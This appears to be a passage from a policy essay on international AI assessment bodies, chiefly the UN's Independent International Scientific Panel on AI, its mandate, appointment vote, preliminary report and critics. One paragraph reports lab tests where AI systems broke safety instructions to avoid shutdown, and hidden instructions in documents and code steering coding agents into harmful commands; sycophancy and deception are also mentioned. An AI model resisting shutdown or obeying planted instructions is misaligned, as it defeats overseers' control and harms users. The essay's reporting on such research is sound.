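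A year later, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a way to keep governments involved without giving each a veto. An advisory council would aim for consensus but could amend or approve the UN report by a two-thirds majority. However, countries that lost the vote might reject the report's findings.

#### An independent report on advanced AI

The annual report would continue Bengio's work. Its academic authors would have editorial control, while governments might do little more than endorse the list of questions. This would let the authors discuss forecasts and other uncertain matters that governments might politicise. Pouget and colleagues proposed that trusted intermediaries, perhaps the national AI safety institutes, combine and anonymise sensitive company data before publishing it.

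An international organisation would provide the secretariat and long-term funding. The study rates three candidates on their expertise and resources, their independence from any one group, their ability to withstand political and commercial disputes, and how much of the world they include:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
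| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes had technical staff and contacts with companies, but most countries had none, and it was unclear whether the network would welcome a Chinese institute. The OECD had long produced yearly expert reports. However, its 38 members are mostly wealthy and aligned with the West, and it decides by consensus. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific organisations, had the widest reach but depended on funding for individual projects. Pouget and colleagues called these ratings initial indications and did not choose among the options.

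They wanted the two reports to support each other but stay independent. The UN could formally request the independent report each year and use it as evidence, and the two teams could share advisers or attend each other's meetings. But neither team should have to wait for the other or change its findings to match. A good report can influence the UN even without a formal link, as the Stern Review on the economics of climate change did, although the British government had commissioned it.

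Time was another obstacle. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late-2024 article on the OECD's AI website, restates the plan and says the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report. Pouget and colleagues had therefore advised Britain to keep its process going until another body was ready to take over.

None of the three candidates has replaced Britain as host of the secretariat, which was still at the UK AI Security Institute when the second full report came out in February 2026. The safety institutes' network has since dropped "safety" from its name and shifted its focus to the science of measuring and evaluating AI, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government.

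## The UN route: the scientific panel on AI

While Britain looked for a new home for the International AI Safety Report, the UN was setting up its own permanent panel. Secretary-General António Guterres had suggested an advisory body on AI in 2020, according to *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The advisory body began work in 2023.

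According to Minkara (2026) of the UN's Washington information centre, the advisory body spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that these discussions needed a common factual basis. In September 2024 it recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Governments accepted both ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, but took another eleven months to agree on how the panel would work.

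### What the General Assembly set up

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. They can add thematic briefs when they think it necessary. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

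The Secretary-General holds an open call for members and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to vote on. He has to balance regions and sexes and take account of countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Governments may nominate people, but he only has to give their nominations "due consideration". Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so.

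The panel is not allowed to study military AI. In June 2025 a negotiating draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. By 17 July a later draft applied the limit to the panel's own work, as does the final text. The panel has since concluded that it cannot cover military misuse of chemical and biological technologies. Some of the most dangerous uses of AI are therefore outside the remit of the only standing UN body that regularly assesses the technology.

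The resolution contains nothing about access to company information. Panel members may consult outside experts informally, but they have no power to demand data and no agreed way of handling confidential material. Suleyman and Schmidt had expected companies to report voluntarily to their proposed panel. Companies could do the same with the UN panel, but its formal task is to synthesise existing research.

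The Assembly provided no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be made public. Governments cannot edit the panel's findings, but they could close it through the Assembly, which may decide whether the panel continues when it reviews the Compact. That review will take place at the session that opens in September 2027, before the first members' terms end in February 2029.

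### The appointment vote

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regional groups.

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on his list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

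The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that the panel went far beyond the UN's "mandate and competence". According to Newsday, she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and she objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members. She urged the UN to keep to its core missions instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

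The panel cannot regulate anything or even recommend a policy, so the complaint about regulation does not apply to it. The complaint about selection is more reasonable. The UN published its selection criteria, but the Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated and who works for the state-owned Russian bank Sberbank.

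American policy had also become more hostile to this kind of work in general. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, calling existential risk from AI an "ideological fixation". CSIS reads his remarks at the UN Security Council as a sign that the administration wants to minimise the role of international bodies altogether. If that is right, a different list of members would probably not have changed the American vote. The panel nonetheless includes two Americans, both university researchers.

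### How much say governments should have

The negotiators had already argued over how close the panel should be to governments. According to Tony Oweke's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could give the panel administrative and governance guidance. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI before he joined the Council, so his account comes from one side of the dispute.

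The final text is closer to the Global North's position. Governments do not get to review drafts, and the UN confirms that it does not review or approve the findings either. Developing countries got weaker provisions: the "due consideration" for nominations, and up to two sessions a year in which the co-chairs brief the General Assembly and hear governments' views. The first session took place on 19 June 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026).

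Governments agreed more easily that the panel needed protection from big technology companies. They were also wary of the UN, whose agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI. Oweke reports that they did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on a group of UN agencies, but the office coordinates the secretariat with help from the other agencies. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, which is meant to keep the UN's own policies out of the text.

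The negotiators did not settle how the panel would make decisions. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write such rules themselves, because governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles. In Oweke's account, governments settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency". At the appointment vote, Britain urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures.

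Oweke's larger worry is that a panel cut off from governments may produce findings that policymakers ignore, though he also accepts that too much government involvement can damage scientific credibility. The UN panel has some contact with governments, which appoint its members, question its co-chairs and receive its report at an annual meeting. But none of this commits them to the findings as line-by-line approval does, so a delegation that dislikes a conclusion can say that it never agreed to it.

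This would have been just as true of IPAIS, which had no formal tie to governments. The UN panel has a better chance of being heard than IPAIS did.

### The preliminary report

The members met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. On 1 July they published a preliminary report, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The UN had described the July publication as the panel's first annual report. It now expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

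The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Most of it concerns general-purpose systems. The United Nations panel found that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but that the means of building it are highly concentrated. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Access to AI tools gives a country little control over how they work. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

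The panel concluded that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Agents are also easy to attack. Researchers who hid instructions in documents and code got popular coding agents to run harmful commands up to 84% of the time.

Other findings concern people a report on frontier risks alone might have missed. In Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images made into sexualised deepfakes.

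The panel drew on the International AI Safety Report for several of its points, including the "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face. Pouget and colleagues recommended a similar division of labour in 2024, but they wanted the two reports to stay independent, and Bengio has chaired both.

The report's breadth also limits its depth. It is 58 pages long with references, while the 2026 International AI Safety Report took 220 pages to cover emerging risks alone. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. It calls the report a baseline, which seems fair.

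The panel had difficulty describing policy without recommending it. It writes, for example, that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", and that liability rules need to take account of AI agents. It also suggests that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" poorer countries. These statements are mild, but a UN panel with a non-prescriptive mandate has to be careful about endorsing UN projects.

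The co-chairs went further in their own statements. In a United Nations press release (2026), Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high on the present path. In the report, the panel promises to weigh the data without leaning towards optimism or pessimism, but anyone who already suspects it of alarmism will quote the press release.

### Disagreement, and the definition of AI

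Part of the panel's task is to document where scientists disagree, but its report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that this obscures disagreements governments need to see. They want the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, set out competing views, and state how confident it is in each finding. Virginia Dignum supports the idea of a panel and sat on the advisory body that recommended it.

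They are partly right. Where studies conflict, the panel often reports both results. For example, it cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, alongside Danish data showing almost no effect. It also lists seven areas in which the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions, including economy-wide productivity and the risk of engineered pandemics. But a reader cannot tell where the 40 members disagree, for instance on how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. In the International AI Safety Report, dissenting advisers can at least add a footnote.

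Tucker and colleagues also complain that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers the harms of existing systems in less depth. This complaint is less convincing, because the report has whole sections on languages, unequal access and children's rights. Their criticism of the method is sounder, because the panel does not explain how it chose and ranked its topics.

Another criticism, made by Salvaggio (2026) in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, concerns the report's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention objectives. Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, thinks this makes AI look like a force of nature. He also objects to the panel's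 statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", replying that companies trained them in a way that rewarded flattery and then released them. Governments that copy the definition might overlook the people they could hold responsible.

The panel could easily fix the definition, and probably should. But the companies' role is clear in the rest of the report, which attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", as Salvaggio acknowledges, and notes that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. He is less persuasive when he treats deceptive behaviour as simply engineered. Developers are responsible for what they release, but they do not intend everything a model does, and a government needs to know about the unintended behaviour too.

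### Members' employers and the panel's donors

Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, which the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. None of the 40 is listed as an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence.

Some industry presence is defensible. The Carnegie summary also recommended including people from companies, and four members cannot outvote thirty-six. But outsiders cannot see how the panel manages its members' conflicts of interest. Members have to disclose conflicts, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. They contrast this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a standing committee to review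 them. Tucker and colleagues propose a similar committee for the UN panel, with rules on when members must step aside.

The panel's funding has the same problem. The panel names its donors, three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture. They propose pooling the contributions so that no donor pays for a particular piece of work. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, discloses that it has also received Omidyar money.

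The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. These investments make it much harder for the panel to ask for trust without publishing its members' interests and the amounts and conditions of any donations, though they do not prove that anyone altered a finding.

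Tucker and colleagues also note that the panel relies on benchmark scores and other material from developers or people close to them, even though it warns that developers largely test their own models. Some of its main figures come from outside the companies, including METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. But the panel does not explain how it corrects for the source of its data, and it has no independent access that would let it check the data.

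### Speed, enforcement and money

The AEI commentary, published before the panel had any members, expressed doubt that a UN body built on consensus and representation could keep up with AI. So far the panel has worked faster than those doubts suggested. It produced a report within four months of its first meeting, in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN planned to present the findings to governments there and expected more than 30 panel members to attend. On 21 September the panel issued a brief on AI agents, a topic its July report had not included among its examples of future briefs. The panel can evidently respond to events between annual reports, although Oweke points out that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny.

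The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had proposed a more regular arrangement in 2025. Each working group would publish a report and then an update six months later, with special reports on urgent topics in between. The public could read these as preliminary drafts as soon as the working group approved them. The General Assembly did not require any of this, but the panel is free to adopt it.

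AEI also objected that the UN cannot enforce its resolutions, and that they would have little force if the United States or China withdrew. A panel that only reports evidence does not need enforcement powers. But the absence of a major power would be a problem, and the American vote has made it more likely.

AEI's doubts about money have held up best. Members are unpaid, which may make it hard for experts in poorer countries to give the work enough time. The panel's work also depends on voluntary gifts from a few donors.

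The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The co-chairs of that meeting will try to get governments to agree on priorities for governing AI, which will be the first time the panel's evidence feeds into a negotiation.
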